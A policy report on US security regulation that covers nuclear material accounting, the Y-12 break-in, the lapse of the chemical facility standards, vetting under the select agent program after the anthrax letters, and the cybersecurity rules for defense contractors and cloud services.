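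None of this reliably stops an employee who takes out a few grams at a time, so operators also have to keep accounts of their material. Suppose a plant starts the year with 30 kilograms of plutonium, receives 12 and ships 10, which should leave 32. If staff measure only 31.7, the missing 300 grams could be measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft, and the operator has to investigate. Under the eCFR's accounting rules for Category II sites, an operator must be able to tell quickly whether it has lost more than one "formula kilogram", which is 400 grams of plutonium. Accounting detects a theft only afterwards, and only because the stolen metal is missing from the inventory. It would not detect the copying of a computer file, which leaves the original in place.

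### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for the US nuclear weapons program. Contractors run it for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, so it follows that department's security rules rather than the NRC's. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal 2012. Early on July 28, 2012, three antiwar activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and defaced the building that holds the highly enriched uranium (Liang, 2012, *Security Snafu*).

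The alarms went off, but the guards responded badly. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), one officer checked the area with a type of camera that policy did not allow for this purpose, and missed the activists although they were in the picture. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard hammering on the wall assumed it was maintenance workers. The first officer to arrive by car noticed the activists only when they approached the car to surrender, and then let them walk around and take things out of their backpacks.

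A fixed camera covering the spot where the activists got in had also been out of service for about six months. The department required work on critical equipment to start within 24 hours, but Y-12 did not class cameras as critical, so repairs could wait. Another weapons plant did class them as critical. When Y-12 staff tested devices, they checked only that a signal came through, not that every feature worked. One officer told investigators that a certain feature, had it been working, would have revealed the activists before they cut the innermost fence.

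When a device failed, managers relied on sending a guard to look. One NNSA official thought that this practice and the frequent false alarms might have made the guards complacent. Complacency and poor maintenance weaken every layer of security, so several layers can fail at the same time.

Supervisors had missed the warning signs. One contractor ran the cameras and alarms, while another supplied the guards. Federal officials rated Y-12's security highly based on reports that drew on the contractors' self-assessments. They received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody worked out how much the faults together weakened the site. Some officials believed they could not order repairs under a new system of contractor self-governance as long as a stopgap was in place. One said they had been told not to evaluate how contractors did their work.

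The activists never entered the building, and its walls might have delayed armed thieves until help came. But Y-12's security problems began years before the break-in and continued after it. In 2004 the inspector general found that two guards had seen computer simulations of the scenarios before a performance test. The DOE Office of Inspector General also reported that, weeks after the break-in, an inspector searching a guard company official's patrol vehicle found a test that guards were due to take the next day. The office's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) reviewed the site's new equipment. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the watchdog group POGO, quotes its findings that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million and that the result still needed "extensive reengineering".

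### The chemical standards

Dangerous chemicals are far more widespread than nuclear bomb material. About 45,000 US facilities made, used or stored them in 2023. From 2007 to 2023, the Department of Homeland Security ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which applied graded protection to the most dangerous sites. *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the program worked.

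The department listed more than 300 chemicals that terrorists might release on site, steal to make weapons or sabotage. A facility that held more than a set amount of any of them had to report it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that came to run the program, then decided which facilities were high-risk. It placed these facilities, about 3,200 or 7% of the total, in four tiers, with the most dangerous in Tier 1.

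Every high-risk facility had to meet 18 performance standards on matters such as fences, access control, computer security and background checks. Facilities in higher tiers had to meet them more strictly. The owner wrote a site security plan explaining how the facility would meet each standard. After CISA approved the plan, its inspectors were supposed to visit every two years, and the agency could order the owner to fix any failings.

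The rules did not apply to some facilities, either because other laws covered them or because Congress had exempted them. Public waterworks were exempt even though many store chlorine, so a facility's legal status could matter more than the danger it posed.

CISA officials told GAO that inspectors had found incomplete or unmonitored intrusion alarms, weak controls on mislabeled chemicals, and missing background checks. The program also checked about 500,000 people against the government's terrorist watchlist and found 13 matches. The watchlist checks cost CISA about $500,000 a year for roughly eight years, or about $300,000 per match. That seems cheap if even one of the 13 meant harm, but a match does not prove intent to do harm, and nobody knows how many others the checks deterred.

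The whole program's effect on the risk of an attack is even harder to determine. Inspectors found real weaknesses, but the evidence does not establish how many attacks, if any, their work prevented. GAO wanted to analyze inspection and violation records, but found that CISA no longer kept them in a reliable form. CISA has not assessed the effects of ending the program.

### How the chemical program lapsed

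Congress had given the program only temporary authority. In 2023 the House voted 409–1 to renew it, but Axios (2023) reported that Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage of a two-year extension before the Senate's summer break. The authority expired on July 28, and inspections and staff vetting stopped. Four months later, Murray wrote for CISA in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that, for the first time in 15 years, the country had no regulatory program for chemical security.

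The program had not returned by September 2026. Facilities now decide for themselves how much security they need. CISA offers voluntary advice, but its active chemical security staff fell from 214 in fiscal 2024 to 52 in fiscal 2025. In its 2026 budget, the administration proposed cutting $40.0 million and 178 positions, citing the end of the program as one reason (quoted in Chemical Facility Security News, 2026).

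Representatives of six chemical companies and several industry bodies told GAO that losing the watchlist checks was the greatest security challenge since the lapse. This small group may not speak for the whole industry. Their complaint is plausible, though, because companies cannot consult the watchlist themselves, whereas they can build their own fences. GAO recommended in 2026 that CISA find a way to offer voluntary checks. The department refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems.

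### Prescriptive and performance requirements

A prescriptive requirement specifies a measure the holder must take, such as building an eight-foot fence. A performance requirement specifies a result, such as detecting intruders before they reach the vault, and lets the holder choose how to achieve it. The chemical program relied mainly on performance standards. The NRC has used both types. It has required power plants to be able to defeat the design basis threat, and has also prescribed details such as at least ten armed responders, a minimum level of lighting and 40 hours of on-the-job training for guards.

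Prescriptive rules specify exactly what a company must buy, so inspectors can check compliance quickly, and they set a minimum that the company cannot argue down. But technology and threats change faster than regulations. The NRC points out that modern surveillance equipment can detect intruders better than the human eye can under the required lighting, so the lighting rule may force plants to buy lamps they do not need. A rule written for large conventional reactors may also make little sense for a small reactor of a different design, whose owner then has to apply for an exemption.

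Performance requirements suit an industry whose sites differ widely, such as chemicals, where the same rules may have to cover a fertilizer warehouse and a refinery. They let owners choose the cheapest measures that work. However, they require more of the regulator, because judging whether a site could defeat a trained team of attackers takes expertise, secret intelligence and realistic tests, whereas any inspector can measure a fence. An owner may also sincerely but wrongly believe that its security is good enough.

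In June 2026 the NRC proposed to move much further toward performance requirements. Its draft rule would remove the requirements for at least ten armed responders, a set lighting level and 40 hours of training. An operator could rely on police for part of its armed response or, with the commission's approval, all of it. A reactor would be exempt from most of the physical security rules if attackers could not cause a dangerous release even with no guards to stop them. The NRC estimates that the rule would save about $45 million to $52 million a year, nearly all of it for the industry.

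The agency says that security would remain adequate and that operators would still have to defend against the same threat. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that owners could "dramatically weaken" their defenses to save money. The proposal was not yet final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the president's 2025 order to reform the NRC.

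The critics' worry is strongest where the NRC would weaken the tests as well as the detailed rules. The draft would cut tactical drills at power plants from four a year to two, and each guard would have to take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year. These changes and the April decision to let operators run the exercises that the NRC observes would leave the agency with less independent evidence of whether a plant can stop an attack, while its rules would depend more on that evidence.

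Y-12 shows the risk of this combination, because federal officials there concentrated on results and accepted the contractors' own word that the results were good. But more detailed rules might not have helped much, because the guards misread an existing rule about cameras, and the technicians who checked only for a signal were doing what a checklist encourages. Mitch and colleagues found that compliance regimes work less well when the institution in charge, the requirements, the checks or the enforcement is weak. At Y-12 the checks were the weakest. A sensible compromise is to prescribe a few basic measures at every site, set a performance goal for the rest, and have someone other than the operator test whether the site meets it.

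## Vetting the people who handle dangerous pathogens

Dangerous microbes are harder to guard than plutonium. A vial fits in a pocket, and a thief who takes a trace of living bacteria can grow more while the original culture looks untouched, so counting the stock, as nuclear operators do, gives much weaker protection. Scientists also have to handle the microbes to study them. The United States therefore puts much of its effort into controlling who gets access, through the Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run the program jointly. Select agents are the microbes and toxins they list as severe threats to public health or agriculture.

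### From a plague order to a federal program

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a company that supplied microbes to laboratories. He faked a laboratory letterhead, and the company shipped the vials. Its staff became suspicious only when Harris called to complain about the delivery and described experiments he planned. Police found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car. No law stopped a private person from acquiring plague bacteria, so Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Morse, who co-chaired the committee that designed the government's response, describes the case in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (2015).

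Congress passed a law in April 1996 that led the CDC to list 42 agents and toxins. From April 1997, any laboratory that shipped or received one of them had to register. A laboratory that already had anthrax bacteria and did not transfer them did not have to report having them.

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organizations. At least 22 people fell ill, and five died. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), another 10,000 took antibiotics as a precaution, and two mail-sorting centers stayed closed for more than two years. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held anthrax, but the CDC knew only of those that had shipped or received it since 1997.

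Congress closed this gap with two laws. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred certain groups of people from possessing select agents. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 required everyone who held a select agent to register, introduced background checks and extended the list to animal and plant diseases.

At first the same rules applied to every agent on the list. In July 2010 President Obama ordered the agencies to pick out the most dangerous agents and protect them more strictly. They chose 13, including anthrax, the Ebola virus and smallpox, and called them Tier 1. By then the FBI had concluded that the anthrax mailer was a government scientist with authorized access, so many Tier 1 rules concern insiders.

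### The case against Bruce Ivins

The scientist was Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years at the Army's main biodefense laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland. By 2007, investigators had concluded that the spores in the letters descended from a single flask, RMR-1029, which Ivins had created and maintained. They ruled out everyone else with access to it. Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which was unusual, and he could not explain why. The Department of Justice also saw a motive, because Ivins feared that the vaccine program would be shut down and the attacks revived it. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges, so no court tested the evidence.

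The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), conducted at the FBI's request, concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The FBI's main evidence was genetic. When scientists grew bacteria from the letters, some colonies looked different from the rest because of mutations. Laboratories then searched for four of these mutations in anthrax samples collected from around the world. The results were consistent with RMR-1029 as the source, but the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and the FBI had not rigorously explored that possibility. The FBI's instructions for preparing the samples were also too vague to ensure that the samples were fully comparable. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) adds that the FBI had not measured the uncertainty in its results.

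Neither review examined the rest of the investigation or took a position on Ivins's guilt. The Department of Justice's *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches* says the case rested on all the evidence together. That is reasonable, but much of the other evidence depends on the flask. Investigators cleared an earlier suspect, Steven Hatfill, because he had never had access to the rooms where the Army kept the flask. If the spores came from somewhere else, the list of suspects would be much longer.

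Even if Ivins was innocent, the attacks give some reason to watch insiders. All the spores belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists isolated in Texas in 1981, and nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it. Whoever mailed the letters therefore probably got the spores from a laboratory, directly or through someone who worked in one. Laboratories in several countries had the strain, so the strain alone does not show which one the spores came from.

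### How the program controls access

Officials first decide what belongs on the list. For human diseases, they consider how badly an agent harms people, how easily it spreads, and whether vaccines or treatments exist. For farm diseases, they also consider economic damage. They must review the list at least every two years.

A laboratory that wants to hold a listed agent must register with the CDC or APHIS and write a security plan. Each person who needs access then sends the FBI a form and a set of fingerprints. According to an overview by the FBI, its analysts search criminal, immigration, national security and other databases for anything that makes the person ineligible. The FBI reports what it finds to the CDC or APHIS, which grants or refuses access. The PATRIOT Act bars:

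- anyone charged with or convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- fugitives from justice
- unlawful users of controlled drugs
- anyone whom a court or similar body has formally found mentally unfit, or who has been in a mental institution by commitment
- foreigners who are in the country illegally
- citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents
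- anyone with a dishonorable discharge from the armed forces

Under the 2002 act, the government can also refuse people whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

Approved staff have to keep detailed inventories. In 2010 researchers complained that they had to record exact volumes even when they moved a few drops between containers in the same laboratory. These records help trace a missing vial, but they would probably not have exposed the anthrax mailer. The National Research Council found that the spores in the letters could not have come straight from the flask RMR-1029. Someone would have had to take a sample and grow more, and a tiny sample would hardly change the amount in the flask.

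A laboratory needs the program's approval before it sends a select agent to another laboratory, and it has to report any theft, loss or accidental release. Government inspectors visit to check that the laboratory follows the rules.

Laboratories must protect Tier 1 agents with three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm and a guard force whose response time the laboratory has determined. Only people with specific approval may enter outside normal working hours. Ivins's presence during those hours later aroused suspicion. Staff attend a yearly briefing on how to recognize and report suspicious behavior.

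The laboratory also has to judge whether each person is suitable to work with Tier 1 agents, before granting access and for as long as the person has it. The FBI cannot make this judgment from its databases. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* calls for ways to report worrying behavior, including one's own. But a laboratory may be reluctant to suspend a valued scientist, and inspectors cannot easily tell whether it judges well. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, they check at a minimum that the laboratory has formally described its suitability program and has enrolled and trained all the workers involved. A laboratory could meet that minimum and still overlook a dangerous employee.

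### What the checks miss

The FBI's assessment is an electronic search of records, so a scientist who plans to steal a culture will pass if their record is clean. The Federal Select Agent Program describes three kinds of insider threat: an infiltrator who poses as a researcher, an employee who is coerced or manipulated, and an employee who turns to misuse after a major life change. A records search might catch the infiltrator, but the other two may have clean records.

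The bar on mental illness is also narrow. It covers people with a formal finding or commitment, but not someone who has only told a psychiatrist about violent thoughts. CBS News' *Panel* describes a 2011 report by a panel of mostly psychiatrists on Ivins's medical records, which a court had released after his suicide. About a year before joining the Army laboratory in 1980, Ivins had revealed a dangerous side to a psychiatrist. He left this history off medical forms but named the psychiatrist on disclosure forms, and background investigators never contacted her. The panel concluded that the full history would have disqualified him from a secret-level security clearance and therefore from working with anthrax.

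Unlike an ordinary investigator, the panel knew whom to examine, had sealed records, and wrote after the FBI had named Ivins as the killer. Its chair, Gregory Saathoff, had also advised the FBI during the investigation. Many people with a history of mental illness never harm anyone, and a rule that barred them all would give staff a strong reason to avoid treatment or conceal it. But nobody took even the modest step of calling a psychiatrist whom Ivins had named. The Army also didn't reinvestigate its staff often enough to make up for this. It gave Ivins a security clearance in 2004, and periodic reinvestigations became compulsory only in 2009, CBS News reported.

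Vetting laboratory staff also doesn't stop people from getting a microbe elsewhere. Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, two microbiologists whom Morse discusses, point out that many select agents live in nature, where someone with some training could isolate them. They accept that laboratory controls do much more to protect against smallpox, which no longer circulates. Someone might also use synthetic DNA to make a microbe, so some companies that make the DNA screen their orders.

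### The cost to research

In 2010 Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure what the 2001 and 2002 laws had done to research. They counted papers on anthrax and the Ebola virus before and after 2002 and compared them with the grant money the field received. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. Morse gives the averages:

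| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Dias and colleagues summarized this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. The laws probably didn't cause all of that increase, because *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive. If the same trend affected all three organisms, dividing by 1.5 to remove it leaves a fall of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

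Even these lower figures may exaggerate the effect of the rules. Funding for research on bioweapons rose sharply after the anthrax letters, while funding for *Klebsiella* research did not. New money often goes first to buildings, equipment and staff, and papers follow years later. Morse, whose own agency helps run the program, adds that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research or for the high cost of animal experiments in secure laboratories. Comparing two periods also cannot separate the effects of the two laws from those of other changes at the time, such as the Army's own security rules. The study is good evidence that each paper cost more after 2002, but much weaker evidence of how much the regulations contributed. It also predates the Tier 1 rules, so it does not measure the cost of suitability checks.

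Some of the harm critics predicted did not occur. The total number of papers rose, and CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports no mass exodus of American scientists. New researchers entered the field, although many soon left. International collaboration grew on Ebola but shrank on anthrax. The decline was in work that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, which the rules should have affected least.

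Researchers' accounts make it more plausible that the rules caused some of the extra cost. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* quotes Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army laboratory where Ivins had worked. In 1998 Hensley waited about a month for clearance to enter its highest-security rooms. By 2010 new staff were waiting six to nine months to enter even the rooms where they would train, although some of the delay came from medical and psychological tests and the Army's extra rules. The FBI's checks were also slow at first. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) found 3,855 applications pending in November 2003, but the FBI had cut the number to 401 by June 2004.

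The evidence for the years after the Tier 1 rules consists mostly of interviews, with few numbers. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, heard from institutions that had reduced the number of people allowed to work with select agents, cut visits by outside scientists or given up the research altogether. They spoke to too few people to estimate how common this was. However, in a survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of researchers agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the rules.

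### Live anthrax from Dugway

In 2015 the Defense Department disclosed that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah, had mistakenly sent live anthrax to other laboratories for years. Staff had treated the spores with radiation and believed they were dead, but they tested too little of each batch to reliably detect survivors. The recipients wanted dead spores for work such as developing detectors, and handled the shipments without the precautions that live anthrax requires.

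Better vetting would not have prevented the Dugway accident, because nobody there intended any harm. The mistake also bypassed the other controls, because dead spores are not select agents. Laboratories that received the supposedly dead spores did not need to register, have their staff checked or get approval for the transfer, so people without clearance gained access to live anthrax. The program changed its rules in 2017 to require laboratories to show that their methods of killing select agents work.

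### Recent figures and changes to the list

In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organizations, about half of them with permission to hold Tier 1 agents. That year, 8,902 people had an active FBI assessment, and the program denied access to 18 people. At the end of 2012, it covered over 400 facilities and more than 13,000 people. The burden of the rules may explain part of this decline, but so could mergers, tighter budgets or changing scientific interests.

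Inspectors made 196 visits in 2024, and the program did not suspend or revoke any registrations. It passed 14 security matters to the FBI. Laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts. One laboratory found its missing material, and the other eight losses turned out to be record-keeping errors. Laboratories also reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010. The lack of reported thefts is encouraging, although laboratories can report only the thefts they notice.

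The list most recently changed on January 16, 2025, when a rule that APHIS (2024) had published the month before removed three species of *Brucella*, African horse sickness virus and a plant disease. The *Brucella* species, bacteria that mainly infect livestock but can also make people ill, had been among the agents that laboratories most often registered with the CDC. Laboratories that held only the removed agents no longer fall under the program, and inspectors can spend more time on the agents that remain.

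## Security as a condition of government contracts

A government can make security a condition of its contracts. Unlike a laboratory that works with anthrax, which must follow the government's security rules by law, a company can choose whether to build submarine parts for the Navy or run email for the State Department. If it wants the business, it must accept the buyer's terms. The government needs little new legal power to set such terms, because any buyer can turn down a supplier. The United States has separate programs for classified work, sensitive unclassified data and cloud services.

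### Classified work

The National Industrial Security Program, which dates from 1993, covers companies that need classified information to do their work. To join, a company must be sponsored by a government agency or a contractor already in the program, and the sponsor must show that the work requires access to classified information. Officials then examine the company's ownership, record and leaders before deciding whether to grant it a facility clearance. The company's top manager, its security officer and the person in charge of countering insider threats must all hold personal clearances as high as the facility clearance.

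Employees who will handle secrets also need clearances. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators interview people who know the applicant, a much more thorough check than the FBI's database search for laboratory workers. Even cleared employees may see only what their jobs require, a principle called need-to-know. A radar engineer with a Top Secret clearance, for example, may not read files about submarines. This limits how much any one insider can steal, although it would not have stopped Klaus Fuchs, whose job at Los Alamos gave him access to the design of the bomb.

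The company must also disclose foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income. If a foreign interest could gain access to secrets or influence classified work, the company has to reduce that risk. If a foreign investor holds a small stake and cannot appoint a director, a board resolution barring the investor from classified matters may be enough. A foreign parent that owns the whole company may have to sign a proxy agreement, under which American citizens with clearances vote its shares and oversee the business while the parent keeps the profits.

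The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects most of these contractors. If it finds serious problems, it can suspend a company's eligibility for new classified work until the company fixes them, or revoke the facility clearance. Losing the clearance can put a company that depends on classified contracts out of business.

### Sensitive but unclassified data

Much of the military information that contractors hold is not classified, but a foreign engineer can learn a great deal from enough of it. Drawings, test results and maintenance manuals are often controlled unclassified information. This is information that the government creates or possesses, or that a company handles on its behalf, and that must be protected under a law or policy.

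Since October 2016, Defense Department contracts have included clause 252.204-7012, which requires contractors to protect this information on their own computers. They must follow Special Publication 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with 110 requirements. For example, a contractor must require more than a password to log in, limit each user's access, fix known software flaws promptly and control who enters its server rooms. It must also report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it and impose the same duties on subcontractors that handle the data.

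For years, almost nobody checked whether contractors met the security requirements. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023), a bidder had to attest that it complied or would comply, and a plan to meet the missing requirements could be enough. A contractor that knowingly lied could be sued under the False Claims Act and have to pay three times the government's losses plus up to $27,018 (as of 2023) for each false claim. Private citizens, including employees, can bring such suits on the government's behalf. But the Justice Department did not start a dedicated effort against false claims about cybersecurity until October 2021.

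### Stolen designs

Foreign spies were stealing data from contractors long before the clause existed. Su Bin, a Chinese aviation expert, worked with two members of China's military to break into the networks of Boeing and other defense companies. The Register (2016) reported that between October 2008 and March 2014 they took data on 32 American projects, including about 630,000 files on the C-17 cargo plane and material on the F-22 fighter. Su wrote in an email that the data would help China "stand easily on the giant's shoulders". He received a 46-month prison sentence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*.

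The clause did not stop such thefts. In June 2018 the press reported that hackers working for the Chinese government had taken 614 gigabytes of data from a Navy contractor. The stolen material included submarine communications data and information on a secretive project called Sea Dragon, according to Fortune's *Chinese Hackers Steal Sensitive Data on U.S. Subs and Missiles* (2018). Defense News' *Chinese hackers steal sensitive Navy program data* (2018) describes Sea Dragon as a supersonic anti-ship missile for submarines, and reports that the contractor had kept the data on an unclassified network. Officials did not name the contractor, so it is unclear whether the company had met the 110 requirements.

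The Secretary of the Navy ordered an outside review that October. The resulting *Cybersecurity Readiness Review* (Bayer, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019) drew on 85 interviews and 31 site visits. It found that the defense industry "continues to hemorrhage critical data" despite the clause, as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Navy Identifies Defense Industrial Base Cyber Shortcomings in New Report* (2019). It also concluded that relying on suppliers to report their own breaches and weaknesses had "demonstrably failed", CyberScoop reported.

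### What the auditors found

On June 8, 2018, the day the Sea Dragon story broke, the Secretary of Defense asked the department's inspector general to find out whether contractors were protecting sensitive data. The result was DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). Auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17, because the contract had expired or the company held no such data on its own systems. They assessed the other nine, plus one from an earlier audit, and found weaknesses at all ten:

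- Eight let idle computers stay unlocked too long or allowed too many failed attempts to log in.
- At least seven did not consistently require more than a password.
- Seven allowed weak passwords.
- Six were slow to fix known flaws.
- Six did not protect data on removable devices such as USB drives.
- Three did not check their systems' activity records for signs of an intruder.

Some of the contractors had deliberately skipped these basic measures. An administrator at one small company told the auditors that requiring more than a password was a financial hardship and not standard for small businesses. An official at another company thought the measure was unnecessary because its building was locked, but locks do not stop a hacker who breaks in remotely from another country.

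The government had done no better. Contracting offices had no process for checking a company's security before or after awarding it a contract, and did not always know which contracts involved sensitive data. In May 2018 the Pentagon had given the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency the job of overseeing this data, but nine months later the agency had not begun. One contractor reported that even classified information had ended up in its commercial cloud and webmail. Neither the company nor the agency it worked for acted promptly, and the information stayed there unprotected for almost two years.

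The auditors did not choose the ten contractors as a statistical sample, so their findings cannot be used to estimate how many of the 12,075 were failing. But later audits make it unlikely that the ten were unusual. Between 2018 and 2023, the inspector general published five audits covering 29 contractors. One of the audits examined how the department and its contractors protected AI data and technology. In four of the five, auditors found contractors that did not enforce strong passwords or multifactor authentication. In all five, they found that contracting officials had no process for verifying compliance. By October 2023, officials had not carried out 24 of the inspector general's recommendations on oversight, some of which were four years old.

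Self-attestation gave bidders an incentive to overstate their security. A company that spent heavily on security had higher costs than a rival that merely signed the form. The buyer could not tell them apart, so the honest company could lose the contract.

### The certification program

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, Congress told the Department of Defense to develop a consistent framework for contractors' cybersecurity. The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), whose main purpose is to check that companies follow existing security measures, though it also adds a few new ones. Small businesses, which make up roughly three-quarters of the defense industry, complained that the first version was complex and expensive. The department simplified it in 2021 and issued the final program rule in October 2024.

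GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) sets out the three levels:

| Level | Information the company handles | Security requirements | Who checks under the 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company or, if the information is defense-related, an outside assessor, every three years |
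| 3 | The most critical controlled unclassified information | 110 plus 24 stricter ones | Government assessors, every three years |

Companies at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. A company without the required status cannot win the contract. An accreditation body called The Cyber AB authorizes the outside assessors, private firms that must pass a government assessment.

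The department planned to phase the program in over three years. The first phase began on November 10, 2025, and relied mainly on self-assessment. The second, due on November 10, 2026, would have required outside assessment for many new Level 2 contracts.

There were far too few assessors to certify every company by the November deadline. The Cyber AB had authorized 92 assessment firms by December 2025. Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification* (2026), published about six months before the deadline, reported that 1.4% of companies had the certificate they needed. Infonaligy is a vendor with an interest in making the deadline look alarming, but ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* (2026) reported a similar figure, under 1% in February. If all the remaining companies had wanted certificates by the deadline, each of roughly 100 assessment firms would have had to certify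 about 750 companies in those six months. Actual demand would have been lower at first, because a company needs the certificate only when it competes for a contract that requires one.

GAO had warned of this in March 2026, when it found that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials told GAO that they could issue waivers, but GAO pointed out that frequent waivers would defeat the purpose of the assessments.

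### The return to self-assessment

On July 13, 2026, the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, suspended the second phase of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program and set up a task force to review the whole program. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, referred to "prohibitive compliance costs" for small companies and acknowledged that there were too few assessors to meet the deadline (Lopez 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*).

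The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that supports small companies, estimated that complying could cost a small firm as much as $593,800 with an outside assessor and $388,600 without one (SBA, 2026). The typical cost is probably lower, because the SBA gave these as amounts that costs "can reach". The SBA was also campaigning for the suspension.

Almost two-thirds of the higher estimate remains even when no outsider checks compliance. In 2021 the department estimated that an assessment alone would cost between $4,042 and $117,768. Most of the expense therefore seems to come from meeting the 110 requirements and documenting them. Those requirements had been in contracts since 2016, so a company that had met them all should already have spent much of that money. The complaints about cost are a reason to worry about losing suppliers, but they also suggest that many suppliers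 had never fully complied.

The requirements themselves still apply. The Department of War now enforces them through self-assessments and a limited number of government-led assessments. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) advised contractors that their cloud security and incident reporting duties also remain. Self-assessment is somewhat stricter than it was in 2019. Companies must enter their results in a government database, and those at Level 2 that pass with some requirements outstanding have 180 days to meet them. The yearly affirmation also gives prosecutors a clear statement to test.

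Whether that deters cheating depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a small firm could save the SBA's $388,600 by affirming falsely, but would lose $3 million (an invented figure) in penalties and contracts if it were caught. Cheating pays unless the chance of discovery is above about 13%. To reach that level, the government would have to inspect far more often than it did before 2019, though it would not have to inspect every firm, since whistleblowers help. Honest mistakes are harder to deter. *Consultants Warn of Overconfidence as CMMC Phase 2 Deadline Looms* (Heckmann, June 2026) reported that many companies were unprepared without realizing it, although the consultants giving this warning earn money by finding such companies.

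The task force received more than 1,100 responses by its August deadline. Davies said over half favored the pause and some reform, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026). Companies that found the program painful were the most likely to respond, so this is weak evidence of the whole industry's views. The Cyber AB, whose role depends on the program, defended the use of private assessors as the opposite of bureaucracy.

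Davies also objected, more substantively, that an assessment shows a company's security only on the day it takes place. The program also concentrated on data and neglected factory machines, which an attacker might sabotage. But when asked how the government would know whether contractors follow the rules without outside assessors, Davies conceded that the department still had to resolve this. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that by late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps.

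### Cloud services

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) comes closer to the continuous checking that Davies wants. It covers cloud services, which store and process customers' data in the provider's data centers. The government started it in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to examine the same service from scratch, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022.

Under the program's traditional process, the service first gets an impact level based on the harm a breach could do. A low-impact service might host a public website, and a high-impact one might hold police or emergency records. The provider must put in place about 150 security measures at the low level, over 300 at the moderate level and over 400 at the high level. An accredited outside assessor then tests them, usually at the provider's expense. A senior official at an agency reads the results and decides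 whether to accept the remaining risk. Other agencies can reuse the same evidence for their own decisions.

After authorization, the provider scans its systems for flaws every month, reports what it finds, and brings the assessor back every year. It generally has 30 days to fix a serious flaw. If it falls behind, agencies can demand a plan to correct the problem, suspend the authorization, or withdraw it, and the provider can lose its federal customers. Since 2025 the program has been introducing a faster process, called FedRAMP 20x, that relies more on automated evidence and less on long documents.

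Under the defense clause, a contractor that puts controlled unclassified information in an outside cloud must choose one with security at least equivalent to the program's moderate level.

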